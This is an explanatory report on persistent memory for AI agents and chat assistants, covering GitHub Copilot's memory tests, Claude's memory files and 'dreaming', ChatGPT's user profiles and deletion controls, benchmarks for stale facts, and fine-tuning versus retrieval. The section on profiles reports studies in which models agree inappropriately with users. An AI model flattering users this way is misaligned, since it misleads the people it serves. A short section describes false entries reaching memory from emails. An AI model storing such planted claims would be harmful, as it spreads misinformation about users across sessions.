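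The first effect is large. Developers left 10% of pull requests unmerged, down from 17%, which is about one more merge for every 14 requests. The second effect is one more positive rating in every 50.

Because assignment was random, a new model or a change in the kind of work would affect both groups, so it couldn't easily explain the difference between them. The tests also used developers' everyday work, which may involve preferences and conventions that a benchmark doesn't cover. That could be why memory raised the merge rate by seven points while context files barely changed benchmark scores.

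GitHub doesn't report the number of users, how long the tests ran or whether it assigned users, repositories or individual tasks to the groups. The p-values imply at least about 900 pull requests and 18,000 rated comments in each group, if each is treated as independent. But pull requests from the same repository tend to have similar results, and treating them as independent would make the p-values too small.

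The outcome measures also have limits. A merged change can still contain a bug, and a developer can like a comment that is wrong. GitHub chose which measures to publish, and nobody outside the company can check whether the unpublished ones got worse.

The tests also don't show which part of the system helped. The memory prompt tells agents to open the cited code and check it, which may improve their work even when the memory adds little. A reset baseline, with the same instructions and an empty memory store, would separate the two effects. GitHub doesn't say whether its comparison group was set up that way.

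A smaller test by GitHub came closer to measuring the quality of the work. Agents first built memories from older tasks in each repository, deliberately oversampling abandoned changes. Copilot then reviewed later pull requests. Memory increased its precision (the share of its comments that were correct) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

### Tests of other memory systems

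Copilot's results come only from GitHub, but *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested other memory systems for coding agents. The agent built up a memory by working through a repository's older tasks in order, then used a frozen copy of that memory on a later task. The main tests used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of 133 tasks that it usually failed. With A-Mem, one of the systems tested, it solved 40.4% when the earlier tasks were all related to the new one. A-Mem added 11.4 points through improvements on some tasks but lost 6.3 points on others. When the history also included unrelated tasks, the net gain fell from about five points to 2.8.

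Chen and colleagues found that the losses came mainly from agents reusing a memory without considering whether it applied to the new task. An accurate memory can still lead an agent to copy a solution that doesn't fit. Copilot's agent is instructed to check that a memory is relevant as well as accurate, but when GitHub planted false memories, it tested only whether agents could spot facts that contradicted the code.

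## Claude's memory files and their offline revision

Claude's memory is much less structured than Copilot's, which stores short facts tied to particular lines of code. Claude keeps a folder of ordinary text files and decides what to write, what to name each file and when to delete it. Anthropic released the tool for managing these files in September 2025. In May 2026 it added *dreaming*, a job that runs between sessions, checks the notes against records of what happened and writes a revised set. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes experiments with both the tool and dreaming.

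### Six file operations

Claude can view, delete or rename a file or folder, create a file, replace text, and insert text at a given line. Claude writes each request, and the developer's software carries it out and adds the result to Claude's context. In an example from Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists its memory folder and finds two files, one with guidelines and one on refunds. It opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first names, and uses them to help with the reply.

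The replace operation fails unless the old text appears exactly once in the file, so Claude can't change the wrong copy of a repeated line. Deleting a folder removes everything inside it, so a developer who might want the notes back has to keep copies. The developer's software has to reject any path outside the memory folder, because a mistaken or malicious request could otherwise reach other files.

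Whenever the memory tool is on, the software adds an instruction for Claude to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to save progress as it works, in case the context is lost. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an early test on internal search tasks. Claude performed 39% above the baseline with both the memory tool and context editing, which clears old tool results out of the context, and 29% above it with context editing alone. Adding memory therefore improved performance by about 8% over editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

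Developers can also leave the storage to Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session wrote each memory. An organisation can make one shared store read-only and give each user a separate store that agents can write to.

### Four layers

Anthropic uses "agent memory" to mean knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions. That excludes training, in-context learning within one conversation, and *compaction*, in which the model summarises the older part of a conversation so that it can continue in a fresh context. What remains falls into four layers:

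| Layer | What it holds | How it gets into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and results | The agent searches or rereads them |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to save | The agent opens the relevant files |
| Linked pages (a wiki) | Summaries by subject, with links to notes and other pages | The agent follows the links |
| Injected text | A short selection of what sessions most often need | The software loads it when a session starts |

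An agent can use injected text without knowing there is anything to look for, but a wrong line in that text reaches every session. Claude may also ignore some of it, since the model follows long instruction files less closely, according to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of the main file of its automatic notes, and this part serves as an index to the rest.

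### Dreaming

An agent writes notes in the middle of a task, before it knows how the task will turn out or what later sessions will need. Over many sessions the notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and facts that are no longer true. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the feature, describes the clean-up:

1. The developer chooses an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past transcripts, and can add guidance such as to focus on preferences about coding style.
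2. The software copies the store and leaves the original unchanged.
3. A Claude model reads the notes and transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries, and adds patterns it finds across sessions.
4. The developer inspects the new store, then either attaches it to future sessions or deletes it.

The job takes from a few minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges its usual price per token, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts. Guidance affects what the model reads closely, merges or drops, but an instruction to change one particular sentence usually has no effect, so developers have to make that kind of edit themselves.

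Developers can review the changes dreaming makes to memory or let it update the memory automatically, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Reviewing means checking a reorganised collection, which takes longer than checking a short list of edits. If dreaming makes the memory worse, going back is easy at first because the old store still exists. After a few weeks it is harder, because agents will have added good notes to the new store that someone has to copy into the old one.

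Going back to the transcripts should partly protect against the decay that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found when models kept rewriting their own notes. But each dream covers at most 100 sessions, so on a long project the oldest experience may be recorded only in notes that several earlier dreams have rewritten.

The launch announcement also includes a result from Harvey, a legal AI company, whose agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in the company's own tests. This means they had been completing at most about one task in six before. Their new notes included workarounds for problems with particular file types, and a few such notes could make a large difference if the same problem had been stopping most of the tasks.

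### Questions about a database

For a controlled test, Anthropic used a task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for agents that learn from earlier work. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it sees the correct one and can write notes for later. Every question starts a new session, so only the memory folder carries over. Running the task without memory is therefore close to a reset baseline.

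Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.644 to 0.833. The older Opus 5 gained the most, rising from 0.564 to about 0.82, almost level with the newer models.

The models also wrote different kinds of notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to get from a wrong answer to a tested rule. Most of its entries held a rule and how Claude knew it was right, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about mistakes. If later questions overlap with earlier ones, some of the gain may come from those stored answers rather than from general rules about the database.

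Sonnet 4.6 gained little from its memory, often because it didn't open the files. It read them before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses explicitly, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 (Lorica 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). That was a bigger improvement than Opus 5.5 got from having a memory, but it only brought Sonnet 4.6 to about the score Sonnet 5.5 got without memory.

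Instructions about what to record could also do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to write down only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory, probably because the rule excluded the confirmed facts and working queries that made their notes useful. Anthropic now tells its strongest models only to make a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. Lorica recommends revisiting memory instructions whenever the model changes, and these results support that.

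### Two models playing Pokémon Red

Anthropic also gave several models a memory folder and had them play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game that takes many thousands of steps to finish. Players earn badges by winning certain battles, so the number of badges is a rough measure of progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. The much newer Fable 5 had 10 files and had won four badges.

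Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. The game kept changing, so the files went out of date and Claude spent more and more time on them. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, in the 17 steps after Sonnet 3.7 started its fourth "main" memory folder, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

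Fable 5 did not record anything in its memory files that the screen already showed, such as its money and position. One top-level file held its current goals, its plans for coming battles and its own rules for using memory. It also had two folders, one for routes and one for lessons about how the game works.

Some of those lessons were unsound. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, Claude changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then recorded the new timing as a method to use after three failures. But the game decides each catch partly at random, so one success after seven failures is very weak evidence that the timing mattered.

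The comparison cannot separate the effect of memory from the model's ability. Fable 5 is better at planning, reading the screen and using tools, so even without notes it would probably have won more badges than Sonnet 3.7. A stronger player also wastes fewer steps, which leaves less to write about. Anthropic could have measured the effect of the notes by using a reset baseline or by giving Sonnet 3.7 the files Fable 5 wrote. Opus 5.5 later finished the game with a similarly small set of notes, but that result has the same problem.

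The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, since they show bad note-taking using up time directly. They don't show how many badges it cost.

### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

Another episode from the game comes closer to isolating the effect of a note. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its entrance in the west to its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance leads back the way the player came, and the player can drop down it but not climb it. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as its landmark.

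At some point Claude recorded that the Center was east of Mt. Moon, though it is on the west side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done in its notes. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west.

The fall should have exposed the mistake, but Claude interpreted it in light of the note and kept the note. Claude ended up back on the earlier route three times. After the third, it proposed to stop, and an automatic reply told it to continue. It went back to the previous city and had not reached the next one when the run ended.

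Anthropic then ran a dream on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found that the location was wrong and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to the mountain and then reached the next city.

Only the memory changed here, so this is better evidence than the comparison of Sonnet 3.7 with Fable 5. But it is one episode, chosen because dreaming worked, so it doesn't show how many errors dreaming misses or how often dreaming replaces a correct note with a wrong one.

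A dream checks notes against transcripts, much as Copilot's agent checks them against the cited lines of code. But Copilot's agent reads the code as it is now, while a transcript only records what an agent saw in the past. If a company changes its refund policy and no agent comes across the new one, the transcripts contain nothing a dream could use to correct the old note.

Outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. The agent scored 0.31 with no memory and 0.21 when it could only add new notes to the old ones. A system that retired outdated memories scored 0.95. Always using the latest entry scored no better than only adding notes, so a memory system seems to need a way to detect when an old fact no longer holds.

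### Wikis built from documents

Dreaming can also build the third layer, the linked pages. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The files total about 420 million tokens, far too many to fit in any context. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

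Claude then answered 25 questions about the collection, which Anthropic graded against a list of criteria:

| What Claude could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions of building | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

The wiki improved steadily as agents worked on it, but on its own it never scored as high as search. Adding it to search raised the score by eight points, or two questions out of 25, so a different set of questions could easily give a larger gain or none.

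The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question compared with search alone. That figure leaves out the cost of building the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, a made-up but plausible number, the wiki would start to save tokens only after

128,000,000 / 20,000 = 6,400 questions.

A support team could ask that many in a few months. A small office might never ask that many, but better answers could still justify the cost.

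These files did not record the agent's own work, so this is hardly a test of memory as Anthropic defines it. It is closer to the document search in the legal research tools, with an index that a model writes in ordinary language.

The value of a wiki also depends on the question. Anthropic asked 24 questions about a set of merger documents, and more than half of the questions required facts from several files. Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where most of the points came from facts that a search could find in a single document, the wiki brought no clear benefit. In a third, the agents turned ten documents into a wiki of 68 pages that was 1.77 times as long as the originals, which would have been quicker to read.

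Several agents writing at once caused a different problem. In a simulated company acquisition, they all entered contract terms in one shared table. If two agents open the same version of a table and each saves its own additions, the second save erases the first agent's work. The finished table was missing some terms and summarised others badly, and the brief Claude wrote from the wiki contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed.

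Anthropic had Claude study these failures, rewrite the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. The new instructions gave each contract its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. The next brief included all 57 facts. Claude revised the instructions after seeing what had gone wrong on this task, so the perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on other contracts. The rebuild also changed both who wrote each page and whether it quoted or summarised the terms, so it is unclear which mattered more.

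### Searching the raw logs instead

Some developers think most of this preparation is unnecessary. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post published in December by the infrastructure vendor Hatchery, Kumar (2026) describes giving an agent the complete log of its past messages and actions, along with a search tool and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, that it worked better with more capable models, and that dreaming added nothing when the model was strong.

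He argues that every note is a summary written before anyone knows the question. Mem0, one of the specialised systems, has a model reduce each new exchange to short facts and drops the original wording. If a later task depends on a detail the model left out, searching the notes can't recover it. An agent that searches the log can choose details after it knows what it needs. This fits the puzzle experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 did best when it kept the raw records and wrote no notes.

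Most of Anthropic's experiments don't test Kumar's claim. The database task compared an agent that had notes with one that had no memory, and an agent that could search its earlier sessions might have done just as well as the one with notes. In the Mt. Moon episode, dreaming found the right location in the transcripts, so Claude could have found it by searching them itself. Only the document tests compared prepared pages with searching the raw material. A strong model did better with the prepared pages, at least on questions whose answers were spread over many files.

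The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Memory benchmarks often ask about a specific detail from past conversations, such as what a user said about a trip, and a capable model can find that with a few good searches. A pattern that shows up only across fifty contracts is much harder to find by searching. But neither company has tested its method on the other's tasks, and both have products to sell. 박정환 (2026) also points out in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that Anthropic's own experiments use different models, data and grading, so their results can't be combined into one ranking of memory methods.

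*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), a broader comparison by university researchers, tested eight memory systems and an agent that managed its own plain text files on five kinds of task. The agent with text files ranked best overall. This is evidence against fixed pipelines like Mem0's and in favor of the approach shared by Anthropic and Kumar, who both let the model decide what to look up. It doesn't settle whether the agent should search notes or logs.

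Preparing text in advance has two practical advantages. An agent that relies on logs has to search them again for every question, while a dream requires reading them only once. The agent will also search only if it suspects there is something to find. If a user asked last month for all dates in a certain format, the agent might not look for that request, whereas a line of injected text would already be in its context.

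The two designs are more similar than their results suggest. Kumar proposes keeping a permanent log and building several levels of summaries from it, which is close to Anthropic's four layers with the transcripts at the bottom. To test whether the summaries are worth having, either company could compare the same agent with and without dreamed notes, giving it the same searchable log in both cases and counting the tokens used for dreaming.

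## Personal memory in ChatGPT and who controls it

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once told ChatGPT that they like Thai food. ChatGPT may take that into account the next time they ask what to have for lunch. As with Claude's notes for long tasks, software saves the detail and adds it to the context of a later conversation. But ChatGPT's saved memories describe the user, who may never have read them.

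### From a list to a profile

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a first test of the memory feature in February, and the feature launched that April. It kept a list of short *saved memories*, which users could read and delete one by one. ChatGPT added to the list during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. From September 2024, it displayed a notice whenever it updated the list.

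This list missed most of what users mentioned in passing, and old entries stayed until someone removed them. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT also draw on past chats. A background process, which OpenAI also calls dreaming, reads the chats and writes down what seems useful. Willison (2025) criticized the change early on in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. Both kinds of memory were on by default outside Europe, according to BGR, a technology site.

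A new version in June 2026 made dreaming the main system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The new version went first to paying subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the computing needed to serve free users fell about fivefold, which made it practical to include them later. Users with the new version can switch back to the list.

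ChatGPT looks for stored context when that seems likely to help, rather than searching a user's whole history for every answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Depending on the plan and region, it can use past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also use details from these sources to word a web search, for instance by adding the user's city to a search for restaurants.

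Users had fairly direct control over what ChatGPT kept in the original list. Now a model decides what to write about them, and they correct it afterwards. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a wrong fact is easy to spot and delete, but that the profile also includes things ChatGPT inferred and the user never said.

### What users can see and delete

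Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and type a correction or highlight the text that is wrong. A list of sources may also appear below an answer, showing which chat, file or email contributed to it. The summary can leave out details that seem less relevant, and the list may not include everything that shaped the answer, so ChatGPT may remember something that appears in neither.

Deletion is complicated because the same fact can exist in several places:

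| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | The chat it came from, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the history | Any saved memory made from it |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
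| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | ChatGPT deletes what the summary shows and stops personalising | The chats, from which it may build new memories if the user turns memory back on |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

Someone who discussed a divorce in six chats would have to find all six, along with any saved memory, file or email that mentions it. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context from past chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

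On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and memories to train its models unless the user has turned this off. Deleting a memory wouldn't undo training that had already used it, because that training changed the model's weights. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces.

Keeping information out of memory is easier than removing it. Temporary chats never create memories, though saving one turns it into an ordinary chat that can. Since August 2026, users have been able to let a temporary chat read existing memories, but this is off by default and can't be changed once the chat starts. A project can also have its own memory, so that no information passes between its chats and those outside it. OpenAI added the option to change this setting on existing projects, also in August (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

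### Tests of recall

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 memory system to 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new system, The Decoder reports. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the same model produced the answers each time, so some of the gain could come from better models.

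*LongMemEval*, a public benchmark from a research team led by Di Wu, gives an assistant a long history of conversations and then asks about it. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the five abilities it covers:

- recalling a detail from one session
- combining details from several sessions
- reasoning about time
- using the new version of a fact that has changed
- declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer

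There are 500 questions. In the smaller version, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history, or 30 to 40 sessions, according to *RecMem* (2026). The longest histories contain about 1.5 million tokens.

*Beyond Recall* puts published scores for memory systems between 68% and 85%, but at least one is higher. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) lists a February report by the software company Mastra with "95% on LongMemEval" in its title.

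Scores this high may be a poor measure of a memory system's quality. Many current models can read 115,000 tokens at once, so they could answer without any stored notes. *Memanto* (2026) warns that results increasingly reflect the model's reasoning as context windows grow. Also, every answer appears in the conversations, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an inferred profile is right.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) deals with the first problem by using histories of 25 to 115 million tokens. But those histories record agents working on websites, and the 451 questions cover topics such as workflows and common pitfalls, so the test is more relevant to an agent's working notes than to ChatGPT's memory of a person.

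### Facts that stop being true

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home to California asks for takeaway that is still available that night. ChatGPT has kept a memory of the user's trip to Singapore, so it recommends 24-hour restaurants there.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, studied this problem in the experiment whose results Bronsdon cites. A simulated agent worked through 160 tasks, remembering which tool had worked for each kind of task. Partway through, the correct tool changed without warning. The experimenters repeated this 50 times with different random seeds and measured how often the agent succeeded after the change:

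| Type of memory | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 21.0% |
| Replaces an entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| Clears everything after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA: retires contradicted entries | 95.0% |

An agent with no memory sometimes picked the right tool. With append-only memory, it kept retrieving the entry for the old tool, because that entry still matched the task perfectly. Replacing entries only after a success didn't help, since the old entry stayed until the agent succeeded with a different tool.

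Suppose an outdated entry comes up with probability ξ and the agent follows it with probability η. The entry then adds at least ξη to the error rate, compared with a memory that has retired it. If the entries that are still correct improve results by *b*, memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

As a hypothetical example, if an old address comes up in 60% of relevant conversations and the model uses it half the time, it spoils 30% of the answers. The rest of the memory would have to improve answers by more than 30 percentage points to make up for that.

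TEPA stores each entry under a key, such as "home city", with a value, such as "Leeds". It counts the observations that support the value (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates how reliable the entry is:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be very slow, because a fact with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions. A second rule therefore uses only recent results, and retires the entry if there are at least three and fewer than 34% support it. With exactly three recent results, two contradictions are enough. Retired entries go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them if they become true again.

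When Zhou and colleagues switched off this retirement step, success fell to 21.1%, so the step accounts for nearly all of TEPA's advantage. But a fixed program made the agent's choices, and a language model might have noticed that an entry looked out of date. In a separate test where DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about changed facts, append-only memory scored 58.3%, while TEPA and a method that replaced each old fact with the latest one both scored 89.0%. Replacing old facts is probably good enough when someone states the new fact outright, as users often do.

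A simulation of changing user preferences is closer to what ChatGPT has to handle. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, compared with 83.7% for no memory. A version of TEPA that also tests new entries before using them prevented this harm by retiring old preferences. It scored 87.2% after the reversal, but over the whole simulation it did no better than no memory.

This approach also needs something to contradict the old entry. A trip can end without the user mentioning it, so a system needs to know the date as well. In OpenAI's example, dreaming changes a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July into one that they went there in July 2026. Remarks without a clear key, such as a complaint about a colleague, are harder to keep up to date with either method.

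### Do profiles make models more agreeable?

Accurate, current information about a user can still make an answer worse if it leads the model to agree too readily. Unlike flattery caused by training, this can happen without any change to the weights. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students at American colleges, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks.

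The team then gave five models ten requests for advice about everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The team counted a response as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile written from those conversations.

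| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information itself. Conversations unrelated to the student also made two of the models more sycophantic, so information about the user can't fully explain the effect.

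A larger study by Meta researchers has better controls. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written as if from particular invented people and designed to invite agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, so a model wasn't penalised for agreeing with a user who was right.

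A one-paragraph profile of the matching person, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, which suggests that the profile's content matters, not just its presence. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with the rate only 2.4 points above the level with no added context.

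I'd put more weight on the Meta study for the average size of the effect, though it used invented people and messages written to elicit agreement. Neither study tested ChatGPT with its own memory. The results give good reason to expect that profiles make models agree with users somewhat more, but the effect varies too much between models to say how large it would be for a ChatGPT user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products could leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. Users can do this themselves by asking the question again in a temporary chat without personalisation. A single comparison is weak evidence, but if ChatGPT repeatedly agrees with the user only when it has their profile, the profile is probably influencing its answers.

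*OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant will agree that it remembers something the user never told it. If the software then saved that exchange, the invented memory could become a stored one.

### False entries from outside text

Memory can also pick up false information from text that other people wrote. ChatGPT can read emails and files, and an assistant might store a claim from one of them as a fact about the user. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a manipulation which would otherwise end with the session can persist once it enters long-term memory.

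One safeguard is to record where each entry came from. The software can then treat a user's own statement differently from a line in an email, and can remove everything that came from a source found to be malicious. ChatGPT shows users some of this information in its list of sources. Origins are harder to track when a model merges many chats and documents into one paragraph.

Another option is to require confirmation before using an entry. In TEPA, a new value becomes eligible for use only after at least three observations support it. If a system always used the latest statement instead, one false line could replace a true fact. Asking the user is safer still, but people would soon stop reading the requests if they appeared for every detail. It makes more sense to ask only about outside text and sensitive subjects such as health or money.

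Expiry limits how long an unnoticed false entry can do damage. GitHub's Copilot memories, for example, expire after 28 days without use. For personal memory, the limit should depend on the kind of fact. A hotel booking can expire after the trip, but an assistant should keep a record of a nut allergy even if the user hasn't mentioned it for a month.

OpenAI's help page describes how users can correct and delete memories, but it doesn't mention a general step for approving a memory before ChatGPT uses it. So a user may first learn of a false entry when it affects an answer.

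## Teaching a model new facts: fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Legal databases, playbooks and memory profiles hold information as text, which software must find and put in the context each time the model needs it. Developers can also train a model on the information so that it can answer without looking anything up. In experiments that gave a model the same material both ways, putting it in the context has mostly worked better, though recent work has found conditions in which training does as well or better.

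### How training on text works

*Supervised fine-tuning* starts from pairs of a request *x* and the answer *y* that the model should give. For each pair, the software computes a loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.1), or about 3.0. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33. After each batch of examples, the software calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, and applies it. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*. Developers can also train on plain documents, using the same formula but no request.

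The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model predicts the training text in the order it was written, so it doesn't directly reward using a fact from that text in any other way.

A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapter replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

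where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, *W* has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Developers can store the adapter separately and undo the whole update by not loading it.

### Retrieval's early lead

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested three small models on 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after the models' training data ended. They either trained each model on the relevant Wikipedia articles or let it search them.

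| Model | No new information | Trained on articles | Trained with ten paraphrases of each passage | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

After training on the plain articles, Llama 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The training also made retrieval less useful. With the same search system, the trained Llama 2 scored only 32.6%.

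The test suited retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the document store. But accuracy rose steadily as Ovadia and colleagues added more paraphrases, which suggests that the models had seen too little text.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took that idea much further. A larger model was given 265 stories and generated up to 700 million tokens of questions, explained answers and rewritten documents about them, roughly 400 times the length of the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on this text, beat retrieval by about three percentage points on questions about the stories. Across two models and three collections of documents, training beat retrieval in five of six comparisons. Combining the two did better still, with an average relative improvement of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

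So retrieval no longer always wins, at least for small models and a fixed collection. But matching it takes a lot of training text. Han and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that a 14-billion-weight model needs 102 times the original text, and a 1.7-billion-weight model 813 times. Producing that text may not take an elaborate method, since Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, got strong results from a small set of carefully written prompts. Still, someone would have to repeat the writing and training whenever the facts changed, which makes little sense for a law library that changes every working day.

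Training has a clearer advantage when the search fails. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a technical manual for IBM storage systems, then let it search the manual as well. On questions where the search missed the right passage, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 79.3%.

### What the model forgets

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities during new training. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes and the training formula measures performance only on the new examples.

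Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, repeatedly questioned Google's PaLM 2-S to find out which facts it could already recall, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of those facts and new ones. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly linearly.

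The most extreme case was a model trained only on facts it hadn't known. After five to ten epochs, when it had learned few of them, it still correctly answered 95.6% of questions about other facts it had originally known well. After 50 epochs, it correctly answered 55.8%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of this loss, but mainly because the model has not yet learned many of the new facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on facts they already knew but that were left out of the training set fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

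Their explanation is that similar names interfere with each other. They invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and trained a model on which country each was in. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model started to get real cities like Milan wrong. With a million such names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the invented places had random codes for names, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points, even with a million places.

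In a simplified model of how a network stores facts, each subject has a vector *k*, and learning a new fact changes the score of an old answer in proportion to

k(new) · k(old)

This is the same multiplication and addition that a search index uses to compare passages. Bergadena's vector points in nearly the same direction as Milan's, so teaching the model to answer "Greece" for one also pushes it towards "Greece" for the other. A company teaching a model about its own products would probably be closer to the Bergadena case than to the random codes, since new products tend to have names like the old ones.

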